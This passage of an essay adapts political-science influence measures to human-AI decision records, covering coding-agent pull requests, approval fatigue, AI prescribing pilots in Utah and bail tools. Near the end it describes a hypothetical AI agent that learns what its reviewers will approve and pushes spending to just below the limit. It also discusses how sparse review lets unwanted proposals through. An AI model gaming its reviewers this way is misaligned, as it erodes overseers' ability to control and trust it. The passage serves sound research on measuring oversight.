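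Dahl's rules would have changed the results more. Representatives described themselves as initiators on only 5% of the issues they were involved in. They mostly supported or opposed other people's proposals, so most of their successes would have counted as vetoes or not at all. Lawrence had a largely ceremonial mayor and a professional city manager, and nobody in its government did what Lee had done in New Haven.

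The notables would have looked weaker as well. Of the five proposals they were behind, the research park succeeded, the Bluffs development ended in the near tie, and two malls and an industrial park failed. One clear success in five is far less than winning 72% of the time. The reputational ranking produced a third result. Bob Billings, the developer who proposed the research park, came first with 300 mentions, while the runner-up had 96. The count gives some support to Billings's reputation but very little to that of the notables as a group.

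The ranking of organised groups depends on whether one counts wins or divides them by attempts. The Downtown Lawrence Association had a higher success ratio than the Chamber of Commerce, 75% to 67%. But the Chamber won about eleven times and the association three, so the Chamber had a much larger success share.

The main finding in Washington, that wealth was a poor predictor of success, held whether the researchers scored organisations or sides, and whether or not they gave extra points for larger changes. The cutoff date mattered more for individual issues. Waiting two more years turned a victory for existing policy into at least a partial defeat on roughly one issue in ten.

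## Who proposed and who vetoed when people and AI systems decide together?

The counts in Lawrence and Washington scored only people and their organisations. Programmers and scientists now make many decisions with AI agents, programs that can plan a task and carry it out in many steps. This work often leaves better records than New Haven's city government did, including the exact time of each proposal and decision. But the records aren't enough to determine who deserves the credit, and a researcher needs some new definitions for Dahl's terms before applying them.

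### Who is the participant?

Suppose a developer at a bank asks an AI agent to repair a fault in the bank's app, and the bank adopts the repair. Four participants could get the success:

- the model that wrote the repair
- the developer who gave the instruction
- the bank, which deployed the agent
- the company that trained the model

Influence scores depend heavily on who gets credit for an AI agent's proposals. Much of the research on coding agents uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests collected in 2025 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, which the people who run the project can merge (adopt) or close. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) counts 33,596 pull requests by agents in AIDev's popular projects, from 1,797 developers. That is about 19 each, so crediting the developers would give many people a little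 influence. But OpenAI's agent Codex produced 21,799 of them, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). Crediting the company behind the agent would put OpenAI far ahead of everyone else, even though its staff probably don't know about most of these changes.

Crediting that company with every change seems wrong, much as it would be wrong to credit a law school with every bill its graduates draft. Unlike a law school, though, the company can alter how its product behaves for all users at once, and a researcher can record those alterations as the company's own decisions. It is sensible to count the bank as the participant when comparing firms, and the developer when comparing people inside the bank.

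The hardest question is when to count an AI system as a separate participant. A reasonable rule is to do so only for choices that its instructions left open. If the developer specified which line to change and how, the AI system gets no credit for the change. Researchers can apply this rule without knowing whether an AI system wants anything.

The researcher also has to decide what counts as one AI system. A product such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps its name when the company replaces its model. A score for the product therefore combines several models, as a score for "the mayor" combined Lee with his predecessor. One model can also run in hundreds of sessions at once. It makes sense to count all the sessions that serve one instruction as a single participant, because otherwise a developer who shares credit equally with 99 sessions gets 1% of it.

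A model's score for accepted proposals partly reflects who uses it. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to whether a pull request was merged in both groups. An agent could therefore do well because established developers use it. A fairer comparison holds the developer constant. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code and found that projects merged its pull requests less often than human ones from the same developers.

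### One software change, three scores

Suppose a developer who runs a public library's website wants it to load faster and gives the job to an AI agent.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the website faster | Developer |
| Choice of task | Start with the slow search page | AI agent |
| Draft | Rewrite the code that fetches the results | AI agent |
| Review | Read the code and ask for a simpler version | Developer |
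| Merge | Adopt the simpler version | Developer |

The rules for dividing credit between a mayor and an aide also work here, and they give three different scores for the same facts. If the sponsor gets the credit, the change is a human success, because the developer sponsored it. If the drafter gets the credit, it is an AI success. If they share the credit equally, each gets half a success.

The developer and the agent each get half the credit when it is divided equally between participants. Dividing it by stage gives the developer 60%, because the developer did three of the five stages. If the library's director had set the goal instead, equal shares among the three participants would give the agent a third.

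Whether a rejection counts as a veto also depends on who counts as the proposer. Suppose the agent opens 100 pull requests, and the developer merges 60 and closes 40. If the developer counts as the proposer, the 40 closures are withdrawals, not vetoes. If the agent counts as the proposer, they are 40 vetoes. If the two share each proposal, each closure is half a withdrawal and half a veto.

| Who gets credit for proposals | Developer's initiations | Developer's vetoes | Agent's initiations | Developer's success share |
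|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Drafter | 0 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Both equally | 30 | 20 | 30 | 62.5% |

The developer's success *ratio* is 100% in every row because the project adopts nothing without the developer's consent. It would still be 100% if the developer merged everything without reading it.

As in a city government, the sponsor rule suits questions about responsibility, and the drafter rule suits questions about where the work comes from. Neither rule separately counts the decision to start with the search page, which may have mattered more than how the agent wrote the code.

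### Instructions, options and agendas

To credit that decision, a researcher needs to know how much the developer's instruction left open.

| Instruction | What the agent does | Who initiates what |
|---|---|---|
| Store search results for ten minutes | Carries out the instruction | The developer initiates the change |
| Make the search page faster | Selects the option | The developer initiates the goal, and the agent the method |
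| Find something worth improving | Sets the agenda | The agent initiates the goal and the method |

An agent can also set the agenda by leaving options out. Suppose a developer asks for suggestions, and the agent considers twenty but presents three. The developer chooses freely among the three, but the agent has already eliminated the other seventeen, which won't appear in any pull request. Lee's Citizens Action Commission was in a similar position to the developer if he brought it only the plans he wanted it to see.

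Anthropic used Claude to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target protein. People picked the targets, and Claude chose where on each target to bind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A count of decisions in this project should credit people with choosing the targets and Claude with choosing the binding sites.

In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic described "minimal human involvement" beyond the information in the initial prompt. That prompt was a protocol of roughly 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, and people can make many decisions in a prompt that long. A researcher who counts only how often people stepped in after the start will miss this guidance, so the record has to include the prompt.

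AI systems are easier to study than mayors in one respect: a researcher can repeat an instruction to an AI system, but nobody could rerun New Haven in 1954 with another mayor. If ten runs all start with the search page, the instruction and the state of the website may have left little to choose. Runs that start in different places show that the instruction left the choice open. Identical starts may also come from the model's own habits, so it is worth giving the instruction to a different model or a person too.

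### Pull requests as initiations

In the pull-request data, opening a request counts as an attempt at initiation and a merge counts as a success. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed requests by agents in well-known projects, which merged 6,774 of them (61%). *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* gives merge rates of 84% for documentation, 79% for changes to automated testing and integration, 64% for bug fixes, and 55% for performance improvements. An agent that mostly writes documentation will therefore tend to look more successful than one that attempts harder changes.

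The other 4,274 requests were recorded as rejected, but many of them involved no veto. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Ehsani and colleagues annotated rejected requests by hand and traced most of the rejections to reviewers who abandoned the request, duplicates of other work, and failed builds or tests. If everybody forgets a request, its author has failed, but nobody has succeeded in vetoing it. The people and software that reviewed these requests would have 39% of the successes if all 4,274 rejections were vetoes, and 17% if only a third were.

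A failed test is harder to classify, because somebody wrote the test beforehand to stop faulty code. It seems best to record it as an automated veto, separately from vetoes by people who read the proposal and rejected it. In 1,249 of the 11,048 cases, no human left a comment, so a researcher can't learn a reviewer's reasons from the discussion.

AIDev also doesn't distinguish requests that an agent submitted autonomously from ones that a person told it to make, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* acknowledges. This is the most important gap for studying initiation, because a researcher can't tell from the label who set the agenda. The data also omit agent drafts that developers discarded before opening a request. And a developer who submits an agent's code without mentioning the agent is recorded as a human author.

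Some pull requests have no result yet. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) codes these as open, separately from merged and closed ones. Work can also continue after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues, who found that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automatic code analysis were still in the latest version of the projects. Somebody had presumably fixed or removed the rest, but a count that stops at the merge leaves out that later work.

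The choice of sample can even change which agent has the highest acceptance rate. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex had the highest rate for most kinds of task, and Claude averaged 66%. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude had the highest rate. The rate for GitHub's agent, Copilot, was no higher than 63% for any kind of task in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, but it was 68% overall in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which included only closed requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with certain licences.

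*Comparing AI Coding Agents* also warns that the data cover different periods for different agents, so researchers can't compare the agents at the same stage of their development. Coding agents have improved a lot since 2025, so these rates shouldn't be used as estimates of what current agents can do.

### Approvals and interruptions

Developers' data cover smaller decisions. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Each request resembles a small proposal, and each refusal resembles a veto. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate at 93%, so a literal count would credit the agent with 93% of the successes and the user with 7%. That count greatly exaggerates the agent's influence if most requests are routine steps in a task the user chose.

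An approval may not mean that the user agreed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the test replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Few of the others can have wanted the command to run, so their approvals are poor evidence of what they wanted.

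The approval rate also leaves out people who have switched off approval requests. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They would therefore seem to have given up control if we counted refusals, but to have taken more if we counted interruptions. Most likely, they had stopped approving each step and were watching the work instead.

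Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the default settings required manual approval, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the product to suit a preference for more independence. Not every interruption is a veto, since a user may interrupt to add a forgotten detail. Neither rate includes corrections that users make to the finished code.

The agent can also ask the user to choose. Claude Code stops for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it, according to AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode*. A user who answers such a question should get credit for the choice. The agent still has some influence over the agenda, because it decided what to ask about and what to settle by itself.

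On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. Willison reports that this "auto mode" would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions in the test. That is a strong argument for the change, but the change also moves many vetoes from people to software. Human vetoes could nearly disappear from the record even if users object to the same things as before. A researcher should score auto mode's refusals separately and record the new default as a decision by Anthropic that affected more users than any single refusal.

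### Who found the enzyme system?

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic credited Claude with discovering an enzyme system in bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme is a reverse transcriptase, and its gene is next to a series of evenly spaced repeats that resemble CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

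Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that people wrote one research brief, which asked for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. The discovery came from a side investigation. While one agent was looking through the DNA sequence next to an odd enzyme, it noted some repeats that were visible "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before it filed a report.

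If this account is complete, people set the agenda and an agent selected the finding. The best argument for crediting Claude is that nobody told the agent to single out that stretch of DNA.

People did more in the next phase. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes Anthropic's technical report: "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Human scientists also did all the laboratory work. Their direction of the analysis is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its scientists' involvement was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful, writing that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

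In *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story that the Irish Times reprinted, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned the discovery. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this work, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts.

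Bot Mutiny quotes Mestre's concern that "this information was used to train future versions of the models". Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

If Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than the company describes, they deserve much of the credit given to Claude. If unpublished work by Mestre's team in Copenhagen somehow reached the model, that team would be an originator, but neither side has produced evidence that it did. If neither happened, Claude independently found something the Copenhagen team had found first, and it deserves credit for selecting the finding in Anthropic's search.

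Other biologists objected to calling it a discovery. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the agents flagged an uncatalogued pattern around a known enzyme. Critics argued that finding an odd cluster of genes is often easy, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't yet know what this system does, so the critics have a good case for giving the find a low weight.

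The same article compares AI systems to tools such as microscopes, which nobody credits with discoveries. The comparison is less convincing, because a microscope doesn't choose where to look next. Journalists also had trouble deciding whom to credit. The headline of SEJ's *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It’s Made Its First Discovery* (2026) credits the AI, while the summary below it says that biologists "had used artificial intelligence" to identify the genes. In the CNN story by Hunt (2026), *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the headline puts "Claude-led" in quotation marks, and the summary reports Anthropic's statement that its lab had used AI agents.

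One solution is to divide the work into four decisions: what to search for, which pattern to report, how to analyse it, and which experiments to run. On Anthropic's account, its scientists made the first and last, Claude made the second, and they shared the third. With equal weights, the scientists get 2.5 successes and Claude gets 1.5. If the research brief had told the agents to look for repeats beside unusual enzymes, the scientists would also have made the second decision, and Claude's score would fall to 0.5. The wording of the brief and the agents' logs are therefore better evidence of who deserves credit than the number of hours the agents ran without human input.

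## What would a human win rate against AI show?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the best reason to want a single figure for how often people get their way against AI systems. It argues that humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden takeover, because AI gradually replaces people in the economy, government and culture.

The argument is that governments and markets serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to look after its workers. That reason would weaken if the state were funded by taxes on AI companies instead. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't, and the winners could use their money to influence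 politics, which would make the trend harder to reverse.

People might lose influence without noticing. In one version of the scenario, they grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so the usual economic statistics would not show the loss. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for research "to estimate the degree of disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A yearly measure would help check whether people are losing influence.

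Even a perfectly counted human win rate would cover only the influence that people use on purpose. If people stopped 20% of AI systems' proposals one year and 2% a few years later, the drop would suggest disempowerment, but the rate would miss any loss of influence that people have without trying to use it. For example, employers treat workers better when they need them, whether or not the workers ask for anything, and nobody would record a defeat if that need disappeared.

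### Vetoes that nobody had a chance to cast

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals in a month. People would reject 20% of them if they read them all, but they have time to read only 10%, which they choose at random. They reject 20 of the 100 they read, and the other 900 take effect unread. The record shows 20 vetoes and a success ratio of 98% for the AI, but people would have rejected 180 of the unread proposals.

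These are unrecorded defeats, but unusual ones, because people would have won every time if they had looked. The school administrators in Springdale, by contrast, kept quiet because they expected to lose.

The same month gives four different human win rates, depending on what one divides by:

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposals that people stopped | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
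| Share of the proposals they read that they stopped | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Share of unwanted proposals that they stopped | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Share of their objections that succeeded | 20 of 20 | 100% |

The first rate is the easiest to calculate and the most misleading. The third comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about, because it measures how often people prevent what they object to. The last is useless here because it stays at 100% however little people read, like the success ratio of the developer who had the final say over every pull request.

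Calculating the third rate requires estimating how many proposals were unwanted, including the unread ones. If people read a random sample and reject 20% of it, they would probably reject about 200 of the 1,000. With only 100 read, the true number could easily be anywhere from 130 to 280.

The first rate can move in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gets worse the next month, so people would reject 40% of its proposals if they read them all, but the reviewers are busy and read only 40 of them, rejecting 16. The AI's success ratio rises from 98% to 98.4%, while the number of unwanted proposals that take effect more than doubles, from 180 to 384.

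Sensible reviewers first read the proposals that seem risky. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposals are unwanted, and reviewers pick 100 this way and reject 60. They have stopped about three times as many as they would have caught in a random sample of 100. But someone who assumed that the unread proposals were just as bad would estimate that 600 of the 1,000 were unwanted. Reading a small random sample as well is worthwhile, purely to measure the overall rate.

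### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 patients after they go out, and then checks a weekly sample.

Suppose the AI performs equally well throughout and physicians would reject 4% of its prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a similar figure from the company, Nolla, which claims that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Suppose also that 1,000 more patients follow the first 500, and that the samples cover a tenth of them.

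| Patients | Prescriptions physicians would reject | Stopped in advance | Noticed afterwards | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 to 500 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 501 to 1,500 | 40 | 0 | 4 | 36 |

If only a refusal in advance counts as a veto, the AI's success ratio rises from 96% to 100% after the hundredth patient. If later disagreements count too, the ratio stays at 96% up to the 500th patient and then rises to 99.6%. In both cases it rises because the physicians have fewer chances to veto, not because the AI has improved or the physicians have changed their minds.

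A physician who disagrees later can still help by telling the patient to stop using a cream. How much this helps depends on how soon the physician reviews the prescription, and the published accounts differ on the timing. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the pilot, describes weekly reviews followed by monthly audits of at least 10% in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office also says that two independent physicians approve each prescription in the first stage.

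Reducing the checks may well be reasonable. The treatments are low-risk creams and gels, and the state requires at least 95% agreement before it allows the second stage. But 100 patients is a small sample, and if physicians reject 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

A low number of vetoes also doesn't mean that people have little influence over this system. It can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance, and it has to turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. People set these limits before the first patient signed up, so a count of physicians' refusals doesn't include them.

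### Who wins when the AI asks for help?

In an older Utah pilot, which began in January 2026, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for a few dollars each. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

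Out of 100 requests, physicians questioned about six or seven renewals and considered about nine referrals unnecessary. The human win rate is 9% if it covers only the AI's recommendations to renew, and about 15% if it includes every disagreement. It could also be close to zero, because when physicians did not agree to a renewal, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and may have renewed the prescription once they had it.

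The referrals are the hardest to score. When the AI refers a case to a physician, it has made no proposal about the medicine, so the physician hasn't overruled it. Counting all 28 referrals as human wins would make people look powerful because the AI was cautious. Counting them as AI successes would be worse, because the physician makes the decision. Referrals should be counted separately.

Later figures show why that column matters. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports Doctronic's claim of 97% agreement with human doctors. It also reports data the company sent to the state, which show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests, or about a quarter, between January and September. A reader who saw only the 97% would probably think the AI was handling nearly every request.

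The people who cast the vetoes may also have a stake in how many there are. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the early results came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. A company that needs good results to reach the next stage benefits when its physicians agree with its AI. This doesn't mean they agreed dishonestly, but it is a good reason to have outsiders judge a sample of the same cases.

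### Thousands of approvals and one large decision

Suppose a health agency's AI makes 5,000 proposals in a year. Of these, 4,999 are prescription renewals, and people reject 100 of them. The remaining proposal is to stop reviewing renewals in advance. People's win rate rounds to 2% whether they accept this proposal (100 in 5,000) or reject it (101 in 5,000).

If the large decision has a weight of 1,000, people get 18% of the points when they reject the proposal and less than 2% when they accept it. But nobody can say whether ending advance review is worth 1,000 renewals or 10,000. With so many routine cases, it is better to report the few large decisions individually than to look for a weight that makes them noticeably affect the total.

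Utah's regulators have begun to weight the routine cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to grade disagreements between its AI and the supervising clinicians. In the early months, the grades ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Grading disagreements is more informative than just counting them, because a hundred disagreements over paperwork are less worrying than one over a dangerous combination of drugs. But the scale grades only the cases that a clinician noticed.

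The disputes over the pilot's large decisions were between people. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter recommending that the pilot be suspended immediately. The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This dispute determined whether the AI would go on handling prescriptions at all, but the AI took no part in it. A count of people's wins against AI would therefore either omit the dispute or credit the success to "people", since both sides were human.

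The state also changed how many prescriptions Doctronic needs before it can move to lighter review. The original requirement was 250 in total, but each group of medicines now needs its own 250, according to the Utah office's answers. This gives physicians many more chances to refuse a renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, and it probably did more for human control than any single refusal. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions like this one, about how much to hand over to AI. Such decisions are rare enough to study individually, as Dahl studied redevelopment.

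### Two systems with the same record

If people follow the recommendations of two AI systems 98% of the time, the human win rate is 2% against both. Dahl's M can still differ between them. If people would have reached the same outcome in 97% of cases without the first system and in 40% without the second, M is 0.98 − 0.97 = 0.01 for the first and 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58 for the second.

The first system might renew prescriptions that almost any doctor would renew. The second might choose which of several suitable drugs to try. A high M does not prove harm, because the second system may account for drug interactions that most doctors miss. A hospital that tried to make its doctors win more often, regardless of which decision was better, would give its patients worse care.

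If an AI system proposes only what it predicts its reviewers will accept, and they would have chosen the same thing themselves, it is a chameleon like Dahl's senator.

But reviewers usually accept a range of proposals. Suppose a manager would spend $6,000 on new equipment if left alone, but approves any request under $10,000. One purchasing agent asks for $6,000, and another, who has worked out the limit, asks for $9,900. The manager always approves both requests, but only the first agent is a chameleon, because the second has raised spending by 65%. A rule that reduces supervision of AI systems once reviewers agree with them often enough will favour both agents equally.

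The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask the manager for a figure before the manager sees the agent's request. Doing this for every purchase would remove most of the benefit of having an agent, but a random sample of purchases would be enough.

### What happens when officials don't see the advice

A randomised trial can supply the missing probability. The best example is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), which studied decisions about newly arrested people at a criminal court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge either releases the person on a signed promise, known as a signature bond, or requires cash bail.

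The tool in the trial, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation for all 1,891 cases in their interim data but decided at random whether the judge saw it, so they could compare the judge's decision with the recommendation even in cases where the judge had not seen it.

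| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the tool recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Judge required cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

If every match between the judge's decision and the tool's recommendation counts as a success, the tool succeeded 75.5% of the time when the judge saw its advice. But the two would have matched 69.9% of the time without the advice, so most of the tool's apparent success was luck in Barry's sense. Its M for getting the decision it recommended is therefore only about 0.06, with a margin of error from roughly 0.02 to 0.10.

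The last row would have misled a researcher in the opposite direction, by suggesting that the tool had no effect. The judge moved towards the tool's recommendation in both kinds of case, but the two changes almost cancelled out, so the judge required cash bail about equally often with and without the advice. The tool seems to have affected who had to pay bail more than how many people did.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, found only suggestive evidence of another pair of effects that an average would hide. The tool may have helped women avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions and encouraged stricter decisions for men it rated as risky.

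Seeing the advice did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that always following the tool would have led to worse decisions, mostly because the court would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble. So a human win rate of about 25% was not too high in this court, though the judge's overrides weren't reliably correct.

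The more influence an AI system has, the fewer decisions a trial like this needs to detect that influence. To have a good chance of telling a 98% rate from a 97% one, a researcher needs nearly 4,000 decisions with the advice and as many without it. About ten of each would be enough to tell 98% from 40%.

A trial also compares AI with people as they are at the time. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in human skills once automation seems likely. If doctors rarely renewed prescriptions themselves for ten years, those working without AI in a new trial might do it badly. M would rise even if the AI had not changed, because people had become more dependent on it. Repeating a trial every few years could reveal this, whereas the human win rate might stay at 2% throughout.

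### Do people rely on AI too much?

The evidence so far suggests that judges don't defer to algorithms in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how judges respond to risk assessments, and finds that they often override the recommendations and that the effects on bail and sentencing are modest at most. In Virginia, one such tool's influence on sentences declined over time, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges were slowly learning to defer. In a laboratory study, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

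A human win rate would count every override as a win, whether it was wise or foolish. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges tended to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

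These results may not apply to newer systems. Most of the courtroom tools are simple statistical formulas, and a judge receives one recommendation at a time about a person in the room. People who approve a coding agent's small steps one after another are probably more prone to approval fatigue, and most of the testers let a dangerous command through. The reassuring evidence from judges is therefore not a good reason to dismiss worries about agents.

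Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected, so measuring it requires knowing which advice was bad. One method is to plant errors, as in the test of the coding agent. Another is to have a second person decide the same case without the AI's help. In Utah's first results, the physicians judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new side effect, the physician might not have known there was anything to reject. A physician could find such cases by interviewing a sample of the patients from scratch.

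### Keeping the count as one indicator

A human win rate is easier to collect than better measures such as a randomised trial, because software already records most proposals and refusals, while a trial takes planning and permission. It can also be measured repeatedly. Utah's pilots have to send the state monthly reports, so anyone who applies the same scoring rule each month can see when something has changed, even if they can't tell why from the win rate.

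A few extra columns help with the explanation. Suppose the people who review 1,000 proposals a month also receive ten planted errors, which don't count towards the totals. In the first month they read 100 real proposals and reject 20. In the second month they reject only 10, so the AI's success ratio rises from 98% to 99%. Three different things could have happened:

| | Proposals read | Vetoes | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
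|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 20 | 9 of 10 | |
| Second month, case 1 | 50 | 10 | 9 of 10 | Reviewers had fewer chances to object |
| Second month, case 2 | 100 | 10 | 9 of 10 | The AI made fewer proposals that they objected to |
| Second month, case 3 | 100 | 10 | 4 of 10 | Reviewers were paying less attention |

The first case calls for more reviewers, or a deliberate decision to accept less review. The third calls for giving reviewers less to approve. The second may be good news, but the AI could also have learned what its reviewers will let through, like the agent that asks for $9,900. Before relaxing the checks, it would be worth asking some reviewers what they would have chosen without seeing the proposal.
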